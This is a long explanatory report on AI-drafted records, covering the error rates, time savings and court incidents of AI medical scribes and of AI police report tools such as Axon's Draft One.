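> DR AMIN: How did you hurt your wrist, Mrs Hale? MRS HALE: I think Daniel grabbed it. It was, er, dark. DANIEL HALE: I, um, I caught her. She was falling on the stairs. DR AMIN: It could be broken. I'd like an X-ray today. PC COLE: Mrs Hale, do you want to make a complaint? MRS HALE: No. I want the stair rail mended. MS REID: The council will mend it by Friday.

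Dr Amin's medical note:

> History: Mrs Hale thinks her son grabbed her wrist in the dark. Her son says he caught her as she was falling on the stairs. Examination (Dr Amin): left wrist swollen; she winced when I pressed it. Assessment: possible fracture. Plan: X-ray today.

PC Cole's report:

> Mrs Hale said she thought her son Daniel had grabbed her wrist, and that it was dark. Daniel said he caught her as she was falling on the stairs. I saw that the stair rail had come off the wall. Mrs Hale winced when Dr Amin pressed her wrist. Dr Amin said it could be broken and wanted an X-ray that day. Mrs Hale did not want to make a complaint.

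The minutes:

> Mrs Hale said she thought her son had grabbed her wrist in the dark. He said he had caught her as she was falling on the stairs. Dr Amin said the wrist could be broken and wanted an X-ray that day. Mrs Hale wanted the stair rail mended and did not want to make a complaint. Action: the council will mend the rail by Friday.

All four records meet the standard, although each summary leaves something out. The medical note omits the complaint, but the next clinician can treat the wrist without it. A doctor who specialises in falls might want the note to mention the broken rail, which would be a disagreement about the note's purpose. An AI system working from the audio could not have supplied "left", "swollen" or the state of the rail, so a good first draft would have included blanks for these details.

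This table gives a change that would make each record fail each test.

| Test | Court transcript | Medical note | Police report | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Adds "hard" after "grabbed it" | Adds "finger movement normal", which nobody tested | Adds "Mrs Hale looked afraid", which PC Cole did not see | Adds a follow-up visit that nobody proposed |
| Completeness | Leaves out "It was, er, dark" | Leaves out the X-ray | Leaves out Daniel's account | Leaves out the Friday deadline |
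| Attribution | Gives "I caught her" to PC Cole | Has Mrs Hale say that she was falling | Has Daniel decline to complain | Gives Daniel the job of mending the rail |
| Certainty | Leaves out "I think" | "Fracture" | "Mrs Hale said her son had grabbed her wrist" | "Dr Amin said the wrist was broken" |
| Fair wording | Removes Daniel's "um" but keeps Mrs Hale's "er" | "Mrs Hale admits it was dark" | "Mrs Hale claimed" but "Daniel explained" | Puts both accounts under the heading "Assault" |

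The tests overlap most in the transcript, where leaving out "I think" fails both completeness and certainty. It still helps to apply them separately, because leaving out "er" fails only completeness, while leaving out "I think" also turns a suspicion into an accusation.

### Who decides what the record is for

The institution usually sets the purpose of the record, since it commissions the system and has to defend the record, and it can choose a purpose that suits itself. A police report meant to help a prosecutor decide whether to charge has to include Daniel's account. But if the police force decides that the report exists to support a charge, the officer could leave his account out and still pass the force's completeness test.

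The institution should base a record's purpose on its list of the later decisions that records inform, and fix that purpose before anyone knows whom a particular record will help. It should also consult the kinds of people its records describe. A list written only for caseworkers could leave out why a child in care moved home or who visited. The child may want to know these things as an adult.

People will still disagree about individual records. If Mrs Hale wants the minutes to say that she does not believe her son meant any harm, the clerk should normally add it as her view. It takes one line, and readers can decide how much weight to give it. A request to leave something out needs more caution. Suppose she asks Dr Amin to keep her son out of the medical note. If she returns with another injury, the next doctor may need to know what she said about this one. Dr Amin should keep both accounts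 and record her request beside them.

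## Drafting a medical note from the consultation

A doctor who uses an AI scribe gets a draft note, arranged under clinical headings, shortly after the consultation ends. The scribe sold by the company Suki also uses patient and visit details from the electronic health record and tailors the note to the doctor's specialty, as Suki researchers Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*.

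Some AI scribes put the draft straight into the patient's record, while others leave the doctor to copy it across, according to *Beyond human ears*. Copying by hand adds a risk of leaving out part of the note.

### What the doctor has to add

Audio doesn't capture findings that nobody mentions. Doctors can get some of these into the draft by saying what they find as they work, such as "your left ankle is swollen". Other observations are hard to say in front of the patient, so a doctor who smells alcohol, or who doubts that a bruise was an accident, will usually have to type that in afterwards.

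Scribes also leave out "the body language, the hesitation", as the physician Rebecca Andrews put it in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*. If a patient pauses for a long time before answering that everything is fine at home, the draft may record only that she reported no problems. The doctor has to add the pause and any reasoning behind the diagnosis that they didn't say aloud.

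### Which errors could do the most harm

The University of California, Davis tested an AI scribe in its clinics in July and August 2024. The results describe a product more than two years old, but they come from real visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reported that 31 volunteer physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes, checked 356 of their own drafts for errors, and rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected it).

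| Error in the draft | Drafts affected | Drafts where the physician rated it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Unsupported statement | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or misattributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |
| Any of these | 114 (32%) | 19 (5.3%) |

At the same rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts written in two months would have had serious errors. The true figure could be higher, because the physicians judged the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. A physician who has forgotten that the patient mentioned weight loss won't notice that the draft leaves it out.

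The unsupported statements with the highest ratings mostly concerned diagnoses and treatment. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the physician had not proposed. Another recorded that a patient had diabetes, and a third wrongly included an instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. The next clinician could act on any of these without asking further questions. The serious omissions removed reasons to investigate. One draft left out a patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication, and another a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

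Small wording changes also altered instructions. In one draft, the instruction was to have blood taken "in 1 week", but the physician had meant one week before the follow-up appointment. The physician rated that error 2, but if the follow-up were six months away, the test would be far too early to be useful.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) comes from Tortus AI, a London company that sells an AI scribe. The researchers had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, using 18 different set-ups. Two doctors checked each note sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

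The doctors found unsupported statements in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). They classed 44% of the unsupported statements and 17% of the omissions as major. The physicians at Davis also rated unsupported statements as serious more often than omissions (22% versus 11%).

A single invention is therefore more dangerous than a single omission, but omissions are so common that they can still make up more of the serious errors. The Tortus study found 286 major omissions and 84 major unsupported statements. The real difference is somewhat smaller, since one missing fact may take up several sentences of a transcript. Even so, a doctor who checks a draft only for false sentences could miss most of the serious errors.

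Unsupported statements were most common in the plan, the part of the note that tells patients and colleagues what to do next. Nearly a third of the unsupported statements were negations that contradicted the conversation, such as "no chest pain" when the patient had just described some. More than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem, and about a third concerned medical, family or social history. A doctor with little time should therefore check the plan against what they decided, then check that the note fully covers the problem the patient came about.

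### What the number of edits shows

At Davis, the scribe's supplier also measured how much physicians changed the drafts. Physicians left 143 of the 960 measured notes (14.9%) unchanged. The median draft had 9% of its words changed, and averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

An unedited draft may be correct, since the physicians who rated drafts found nothing of concern in two-thirds of them. Heavy editing doesn't prove that a draft was wrong. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave full marks to all 26 drafts they rated, but typically changed about a third of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. They may have preferred their own phrasing. Taylor recommends monitoring both heavily edited and unedited notes over time, which is a sensible way to spot changes. If a physician's edits fall from 20% of words to 2%, the hospital should compare some of that physician's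 notes with recordings before concluding that the scribe has improved.

### How the template changes the errors

The same language model can make many more or many fewer errors depending on its instructions. Asgari and colleagues tested each set-up on 25 consultations. Four of them gave these results:

| Set-up | Major unsupported statements | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
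| Original structured instructions | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised template and writing rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| List the facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Separate fields for each problem, final version | 2 | 0 | 54 |

Under the revised rules, the model had to state whether the patient had drug allergies, include important negative findings and list each medicine with its dose, frequency and purpose. It could also mark a problem's status "unknown" if nobody had mentioned it. This option is a useful safeguard because an empty space in a template can lead a model to fill it. However, the team changed several instructions at once, so nobody can tell which ones helped.

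Asking the model to list the facts before writing the note produced far more errors of every kind. A supplier can make such a change in an update that looks harmless to the doctor because the note keeps the same headings. The hospital would discover the extra errors only by testing the notes again.

The company's researchers concluded that their best set-ups made fewer errors than people do. For the human error rate, they relied on an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note. That comparison is weak, because different checkers counted the human errors by different rules. The researchers also scored their instructions on the same consultations they used to refine them, so the best set-up might do worse on new patients. Since GPT-4 received written transcripts, the study couldn't measure mistakes in speech recognition.

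### Access to the patient's record, and length

A scribe without access to the patient's record has to get names, ages and dates from the conversation, and it may invent them. In the comparison of three commercial scribes described earlier, Fox and colleagues gave the products no patient records, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified failure. The figure fell to 24.8% when they excluded invented identities and dates. A connected record would normally supply those details, but they did not rerun the scribes with records attached, so the drop is an estimate of the benefit.

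A scribe with access to the record can also copy outdated facts into the note. If the medication list still includes a drug that the patient stopped last year, the scribe might write that she takes it, even though nobody mentioned it in the visit. The draft should show which facts came from the conversation and which came from the record, so that the doctor can check the facts from the record with the patient.

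Longer notes capture more, but they take longer to check. Clinicians disagree about the right length. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, 18 physicians rated AI notes 4.7 out of 5 for succinctness on average, while 12 psychologists rated them 3.7. An institution could let each profession choose how much narrative it wants, as long as the allergies, medicines and plan appear in full in every version.

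### How AI drafts compare with human notes

The largest comparison of products comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. Ashok Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 human clinicians, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters, who did not know whether a human or an AI had written each note, scored the notes on a version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) that gives up to five points for each of ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation.

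The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. The gap was widest for a patient with acute low back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026). Epocrates reports that this recording had background noise. The gap was also unusually wide for a visit in which the patient and the clinician wore masks. A hospital should therefore test an AI scribe in its noisiest rooms, with the microphones it will use in practice.

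Across the five cases, the AI notes had their largest shortfall in thoroughness. Palm and colleagues found the opposite when they tested Suki's scribe on recordings of 97 real visits from October 2024. Physicians who had not been at the visits wrote notes from the same recordings, and two clinicians compared each pair without knowing which note was AI-written. They rated the AI notes more thorough but less accurate and less succinct. The overall scores were almost equal: 4.20 out of 5 for the AI notes and 4.25 for the physicians' notes.

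Differences in the recordings probably explain part of the disagreement. Suki's researchers excluded recordings with very poor audio, while Reddy's team deliberately included noise and masks. Reddy's results also combine 11 products, and contracts did not allow the researchers to interpret results for specific vendors, according to Federal Practitioner. A hospital therefore can't tell from the study whether the scribe it is considering was among the best or the worst.

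In Suki's study, the reviewers found unsupported statements in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, but they still preferred the AI notes overall, by 47% to 39%. A note can be well organised and pleasant to read and still contain something nobody said. A hospital that chooses a scribe by asking doctors which notes they like may therefore choose the wrong one.

The reviewers found inventions in one in five of the physicians' notes, which seems high given that the physicians were writing from a recording with no patient waiting. The reviewers may have counted some reasonable inferences as inventions.

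Human notes may be worse in ordinary practice than in either study. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each with one note by the clinician and one by the AI scribe for the same appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, although the AI notes scored slightly lower on accuracy. Eighteen pairs are too few to be conclusive, but all three studies found the scribes' notes less accurate.

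Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows* reports that Suki's researchers have since argued that PDQI-9 is poorly suited to AI notes, because it measures general qualities such as organisation and was not designed to find a language model's errors. Suki has an interest in how people judge its product, but the criticism applies to its own favourable results as much as to Reddy's. An average score can hide one invented drug in an otherwise excellent note. None of these comparisons covered the doctor-corrected version of the note, which is the one other clinicians read.

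### How much time doctors save

The clearest evidence on whether AI scribes save time comes from a randomised trial in *NEJM AI*, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). Researchers assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a scribe called Nabla or work as usual for two months from November 2024. Physicians using Nabla cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with those working as usual. Those using DAX cut it by 1.7%, which was too small to distinguish from no change. The margins of error for the two tools overlap, so the trial doesn't prove that Nabla saves more time than DAX.

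Physicians used their scribe in only about a third of visits, so the saving in those visits may have been larger. Both groups also reported less burnout, but the researchers want larger trials to confirm this.

The trial provides much less evidence about errors. Physicians answered a survey about how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, and the average answer for both products was close to "occasionally". The researchers recorded one mild adverse event. The survey can't give an error rate because physicians could report only the mistakes they noticed.

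A larger 2026 study at five American academic health systems compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that scribe users spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, and saw about one extra patient every two weeks. According to ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026), their after-hours work in the record did not fall significantly, and the researchers did not assess the quality of the notes.

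For a doctor who sees 16 patients in eight hours, saving 13.4 minutes works out to about 50 seconds per patient. That is the saving after whatever time these clinicians spent checking the drafts. If a hospital asked them to spend one more minute checking each draft, the saving would disappear.

AI scribes may save more time in some settings. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that doctors in an emergency department spent 72.6 seconds (28%) less on documentation per patient when they used a scribe. This was not a randomised trial, so doctors may have chosen the scribe for visits that suited it.

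The two-state randomised trial described earlier did assess note quality. Average ratings ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5 across the qualities measured, and the researchers saw no decline in the software's performance, Consultant360 reports. These results are reassuring about the typical note, but a rare dangerous error barely changes the averages, as with PDQI-9 scores.

### What Ontario's auditor found

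The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province chose its AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers from which doctors and other health professionals could buy. It gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The auditor reviewed the medical professionals' comments.

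All 20 approved products had made errors. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or a finding of "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details of a patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

These figures count products, so they don't mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. A product that made this mistake once in two attempts counts the same as one that makes it often. The suppliers also produced their notes unsupervised. They signed statements that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor pointed out that a supplier could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result, so real performance could have been worse than the tests suggested.

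Such products won approval because accuracy counted for little in the scoring. It was worth 20 of the 530 available points (4%), while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). Suppliers needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy, so a product could score zero for accuracy and still pass. The 20 approved suppliers averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

The auditor recommended minimum scores for accuracy and live demonstrations in future purchases. A buyer should go further and treat some errors, such as recording the wrong drug, as disqualifying until the supplier fixes them, so that points for local offices cannot offset them. The auditor also found that the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note, and recommended that suppliers add this step.

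### The consent that a patient says he never gave

Jose Saucedo read the notes from his July 2025 appointment at a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego and learned that the clinic had recorded the visit. According to his lawsuit, the notes falsely stated that he had been told about the recording and had consented. The suit, described in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025), alleges that the AI scribe, made by Abridge, automatically added statements that patients "were advised" and "consented".

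Saucedo filed the proposed class action in a California court in late November 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it. Saucedo seeks damages and corrections to medical records, and estimates in the suit that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. These are allegations, and Sharp told de Marco it could not comment on a pending case.

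If the allegation is true, the false statement may have come from a standard sentence in a template rather than from a language model inventing it. A template error would be easier to fix, but it would affect far more people than an occasional invention, because the same false sentence would appear in the notes of every patient who wasn't asked for consent.

The sentence would also be hard for a doctor to notice, because it looks like routine administrative text and doesn't affect treatment. At Davis, one physician gave a risk rating of 0 to a draft containing invented advice about substance abuse. That rating may be right for the patient's treatment, but the invented advice would be important evidence in a later dispute about whether the doctor had warned the patient.

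A scribe should therefore never write by default that a patient consented, received a warning or understood the risks. The draft should leave these statements blank until the clinician confirms that the conversation took place.

Hospitals may also have to answer for how they set up such tools. In April 2026, another group of patients sued Sutter Health and Memorial Health Services, two Californian health care organisations, in federal court. Their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) describes Sutter as responsible for "implementing and overseeing" the documentation tools used in its clinics, including AI tools.

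## Drafting a police report from body-camera audio

Body-camera audio is usually harder to work from than a doctor's recording because it may contain traffic, a police radio and several people shouting at once. The officer has to turn the AI's draft into an account they can defend in court.

### How Draft One produces a report

The steps below come from Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), which the company revised in May.

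When an officer stops recording, the audio uploads to Axon's evidence system, which transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words.

*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Axon's engineers, states that the system does not use the incident type or charge to generate the text, so that the draft reflects only the transcript. However, in departments that use Axon's own records system, the draft also includes whatever the officer has already entered in the report's other fields. A department can check whether the charge affects the wording by generating drafts from one recording under two different charges.

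Next, the officer can type or dictate notes on points that the software flags as unclear in the transcript, and the language model works them into the narrative. This is a sensible way to supply what the microphone missed, but Draft One doesn't store the notes, and its log shows only that the officer provided some. If a sentence in the report has no match in the recording, a defence lawyer can't tell whether it came from the officer's notes or from the model. Departments can also let officers skip the recording and generate a draft from notes alone.

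The model then writes the narrative, by default in the first person. It leaves a bracketed blank wherever the transcript lacks something the report needs. Axon's sample draft for a speeding stop has seven blanks, including one for how the officer measured the speed and one for why the driver got a warning instead of a citation. Draft One blocks submission while any blank remains, but an officer can delete a blank instead of filling it in.

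Departments can turn on two further safeguards. One inserts absurd errors in the draft, such as a criminal sentenced "to walk the plank in a community pool", and blocks submission until the officer removes them. The other requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can meet this requirement without checking the facts.

Finally, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report, that it is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events" and that they are willing to testify to it. The report then goes to a supervisor, or the officer copies it into the department's own system.

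By default, Draft One blocks drafts of reports about felonies or arrests, but a department can lift both limits. The log records the incident details entered with each request, so a supervisor can see whether an officer changed them to get around a block. When a department creates a new type of user account, the default settings let those users read transcripts and generate drafts but not play the recordings, which makes the drafts harder to check. The department should give them access to the recordings before it lets them use Draft One.

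### What the audio leaves out

Axon confirms in its guide that Draft One still works from sound alone. The draft will leave out how close two people stood and how hard an officer gripped someone's arm unless somebody mentions them. These details often determine whether an arrest or a use of force was lawful.

The bracketed blanks only partly solve this. A transcript of a speeding stop suggests that the officer measured the speed somehow, so the model can leave a blank for the method. If a man silently holds up his empty hands before an officer grabs him, nothing in the transcript suggests that anything is missing.

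Axon advises officers to narrate events, repeat back what people tell them and, because Draft One supports only English, translate aloud. This puts more into the draft, but in the officer's words. If a witness on a noisy street says "he sort of bumped her" and the officer replies, "So he pushed her?", the draft may state that the witness reported a push, because the camera picks up the officer best.

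Some competing products also use the video. Code Four, made by a start-up founded in 2025, works from both audio and video, according to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025). In principle, it could report the raised hands.

Using video can also introduce new errors. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested four AI systems, none of them a commercial report-writing product, on 27 publicly released British body-camera recordings totaling 118 minutes. The best system overall, the researchers' own combination of models, attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker, and 13.6% of the events it reported, such as an officer handcuffing someone, were not supported by the footage. Most of the recordings came from news outlets and showed unusually serious incidents, so error rates for routine stops could be quite different. A department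 considering a video-based product should run a similar test on its own footage.

### Whether it saves time

The best evidence is the randomised trial of 85 officers and 755 reports mentioned earlier, which Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) report in *No Man's Hand*. They ran it in the police department of Manchester, New Hampshire, assigning 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They used the records system's timestamps to measure the time between an officer opening a report and submitting it.

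The trial found no significant difference in report-writing time between officers with Draft One and those without it. In the main analysis, reports by officers with Draft One took about 30 minutes less on average, but the margin of error was about 78 minutes in either direction because a few reports took far longer than the rest. Without the longest 5%, reports by officers with Draft One took about 3 minutes more than the others, which averaged 47 minutes, and the margin of error fell to about 7 minutes. The results are consistent with a small saving, but they are hard to reconcile with the 82% saving Axon advertised.

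One likely reason is that the narrative is only part of a report. Officers also fill in an entry for each person they spoke to and each piece of property they collected, which Draft One did not do for them. Many officers already used templates for common offences. Lieutenant Matthew Barter, who worked on the study, also blames the time officers spent checking and correcting drafts, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* The trial covered one department and used a 2024 version of the product built on GPT-4. A newer version might do better.

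Axon's figures rely heavily on what officers report. Kulkarni and colleagues found that users claimed to save 21.93 minutes per report, or about 42%. Officers' impressions are less reliable than timestamps. In a survey after the Manchester trial, 48% of the officers who had used Draft One said it saved them time (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025, *Writing at the speed of hype*). Some of them may have been right about their own reports, but the group as a whole was no faster. Barter attributes this impression to drafting with AI taking less thought, which "feels like time savings".

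Departments probably disagree about the time savings partly because some check the drafts more than others. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, turned on the planted errors during its trial of Draft One, found the time savings less impressive and dropped the software. In nearby Heber City, where police were testing Draft One and Code Four, the planted errors were off and the chief had not heard of the setting. He later said that officers could finish a report in about 10 minutes instead of an hour, according to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026). Police in Anchorage, Alaska, ended a three-month trial of Draft One because reviewing the drafts used up much of the time saved, according to the digital rights group EFF.

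### Whether the reports are better

Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the Manchester trial, later ran a triple-blind experiment on report quality. In it, 92 police supervisors rated 80 reports from a randomised trial without knowing which ones involved AI. The supervisors had an average of about 22 years' experience of approving reports. According to the ACLU, officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80 reports.

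The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. The estimated effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile for perceived accuracy to the 36th. Adams gives a p-value of 0.038, which means a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if AI made no difference. The supervisors' overall quality ratings did not differ reliably between the two groups. They approved about 22% of the reports in both groups, and their guesses about which reports used AI were no better than chance.

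Perceived accuracy is how accurate a report seems to an experienced reader. A supervisor can notice that the times don't add up, that a suspect is mentioned without being introduced, or that there is no explanation of how the officer knew something. But if the report says a man "fled" when he walked, the supervisor can't tell from reading it. A report can therefore score well even though it is false, or score badly because it is clumsy. The study is a reason to suspect that AI-assisted reports contain more errors, but someone would have to compare them with the footage to confirm it.

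The accuracy result is also statistically fragile because it rests on only 20 AI-assisted reports. Supervisors rated several qualities besides accuracy, which made it more likely that at least one difference would be significant by chance. Adams points out that all six estimates favoured the reports written without AI, but this is weaker support than it sounds because a supervisor who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything.

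The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect from a tool that works only from audio, but approved them as often as the rest. This suggests that polished AI prose can fool even experienced managers, although the ACLU concludes that it does not.

Axon reached a more favourable conclusion in its own double-blind study, Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*.

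| | Adams's study | Axon's study |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 80 from a randomised trial, 20 of them AI-assisted | 118 from Axon's customers, half of them AI-assisted |
| Reviewers | 92 police supervisors | 24 experts in policing, criminal law, or equity and inclusion |
| Accuracy | AI-assisted reports rated lower | Not rated |
| Other results | No reliable difference in overall quality | AI-assisted reports rated higher for terminology and coherence, and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity |

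On a five-point scale, Axon's reviewers gave the AI-assisted reports 4.20 for terminology and 4.05 for coherence, compared with 3.97 and 3.75 for the others. The AI-assisted reports also used fewer forceful words about suspects, such as "run" instead of "walk". That could make them fairer, or less exact when the suspect did run.

Axon, which sells Draft One, chose the reports and the scales. It drew the reports from customers who share data with it and did not randomly assign officers to use AI, so officers who chose Draft One might have been better writers or had simpler cases. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the sample as "113 pairs", but the two groups of reports came from different incidents. Axon's summary credits careful calibration with keeping the narratives "factual and reliable", but none of the five scales measured factual accuracy.

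The two studies partly agree. AI makes reports more polished, and Adams's text analysis found longer words and more complex sentences. Such prose may seem more professional to a reviewer but be harder for a juror to follow.

### Incidents in Utah, Illinois and Arizona

The best-known error by one of these tools is a draft report in which an officer turned into a frog, but its details are uncertain. In the usual version, it happened in Heber City in December 2025, while *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Heber City sergeant Rick Keel gave this account in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, and Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeated it.

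But Heber City's police chief had told his city council a very similar story in late October, before his department began its trial. He had heard it from his son-in-law, an officer in West Jordan, and thought the film was a Harry Potter one. The Park Record quotes him as saying "a magic book appeared and began granting wishes". There may have been two such drafts, or one story that changed as people retold it. Neither news report names the product, so the story is poor evidence against any particular company.

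An immigration agent in Illinois used a general chatbot instead of a report-writing product. In a November 2025 opinion on how immigration agents had treated protesters and others in the Chicago area, federal judge Sara Ellis included a footnote describing body-camera footage of the agent asking ChatGPT to write a use-of-force narrative from a brief sentence and several images (Fortune, 2025). She wrote that using ChatGPT this way undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports" when compared with the footage (FOX 32 Chicago, *Judge's 200-page report reveals new details on federal immigration crackdown in Chicago*).

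Ellis did not find that ChatGPT had caused a particular error. But a sentence and a few pictures can't establish the order of events, what people said or why the agent used force. If the narrative included those details, ChatGPT must have supplied them without evidence. Draft One works from a recording and logs its use. A department that buys it should also forbid officers from using general chatbots, because their use may leave the department with no log.

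In November 2026, a judge in Maricopa County, Arizona, released a man arrested on suspicion of driving under the influence. The judge said that the AI-generated report made it impossible to determine probable cause (Hatchett, 2026, *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*). The judge learned that AI had been used from a disclosure in the report (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). The judge did not rule out the case returning to court (ABC News, 2026, *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*).

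The court raised a similar objection in a domestic violence arrest in the nearby town of Gilbert. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) attributes both objections to too little information about what the AI had done. If a judge is told only that an officer used AI, the judge has a reason to doubt the report but no way to resolve that doubt. If the officer had listed what they personally saw, such as the car drifting across a lane, the judge could have assessed probable cause from those facts. If a department responded by disclosing less, judges would still lack the information they need, and they would not be told that AI was involved.

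### Which errors a reader can see

Some errors are obvious from the draft, but others can be found only by checking the recording. The examples in this table are invented, except for the one about the frog.

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd statement | The officer turns into a frog | Read the draft |
| Statement added by the language model | "He became aggressive", when the transcript only has him asking for a lawyer | Compare the draft with the transcript |
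| Misheard word | "I did hit him" instead of "I didn't hit him" | Listen to the audio |
| Misattribution | The driver says "that's mine", when it was the passenger | Listen to the audio, and watch the video if the voices are similar |
| Missing silent act | The man's raised hands | Watch the video |
| Missing observation that no camera records | The smell of cannabis in the car | Ask the officer |

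Dialogue from a background film can also cause errors that are much harder to notice. If the television had been showing a crime drama in which someone said "he's got a gun", the draft might have included a gun, which would not have looked strange in a police report.

Draft One plants errors as absurd as the frog. Removing them proves that the officer read those sentences, but not that the officer compared the rest of the report with the recording. Planting a plausible error, such as a wrong street or a missing "not", would be a better test. It would also be riskier, because an officer who missed the error could file a false report. The software would therefore have to remove any remaining planted errors before the report is submitted.

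Draft One displays the transcript and the recording beside the draft. Officers in a hurry will probably check the draft against the transcript because reading is quicker than listening, but this won't catch a misheard word that appears in both. For statements that could decide the case, such as a confession, a threat or consent to a search, the officer should play the recording.

### The case for using it

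Supporters argue that departments are understaffed and that officers would do more good on patrol than at a desk. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that at least half of a police department's workload could be automated, Proof News reports. Axon and Code Four both claim that officers spend up to 40% of their time writing reports. That figure is less reliable than it sounds, since Kulkarni and colleagues support it with a survey from 1992. The staffing argument is the weakest part of the case for Draft One because the Manchester trial found no time saving.

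A better argument for AI drafts is that they can include details an officer might miss. An Oklahoma City sergeant told the Associated Press that a draft of his report on a search was "100% accurate", according to Fortune (2024). It included the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned and the sergeant did not remember hearing. A tired officer with ten reports to finish may leave out a detail like this that could help identify or clear a suspect.

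It also causes a problem with the signature, because Axon's standard statement has the officer certify that the report matches their recollection, and this sergeant had no recollection of the colour. He could truthfully have written that another officer gave the colour on the recording. Reports should attribute such details to the recording, so that nobody later questions the officer as a witness to them.

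AI can also make reports easier to read. Supervisors have long complained about spelling and grammar in police reports, and a prosecutor can misread a muddled sentence. An officer could write the account first and have AI correct only the language, which would keep the officer's own choice of facts. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, Adams recommends a similar approach in which officers start with their own notes or outline, let the AI shape them into prose, then edit every sentence.

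### Prosecutors who refuse or warn

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police in 2024 that it would not accept report narratives written with AI assistance. Other prosecutors have been less strict. In September 2026, the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, advised police to "be cautious" (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). After the two Arizona cases, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office emailed police agencies about their AI disclosures and proposed wording for the disclosures (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

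Prosecutors have to defend the report in court, often without having chosen the software. In the RTI International interview, former deputy police chief Christian Quinn says the worst outcome would be an officer saying under cross-examination that the AI wrote the report and the officer only signed it. Quinn wants departments to consult prosecutors before adopting these tools.

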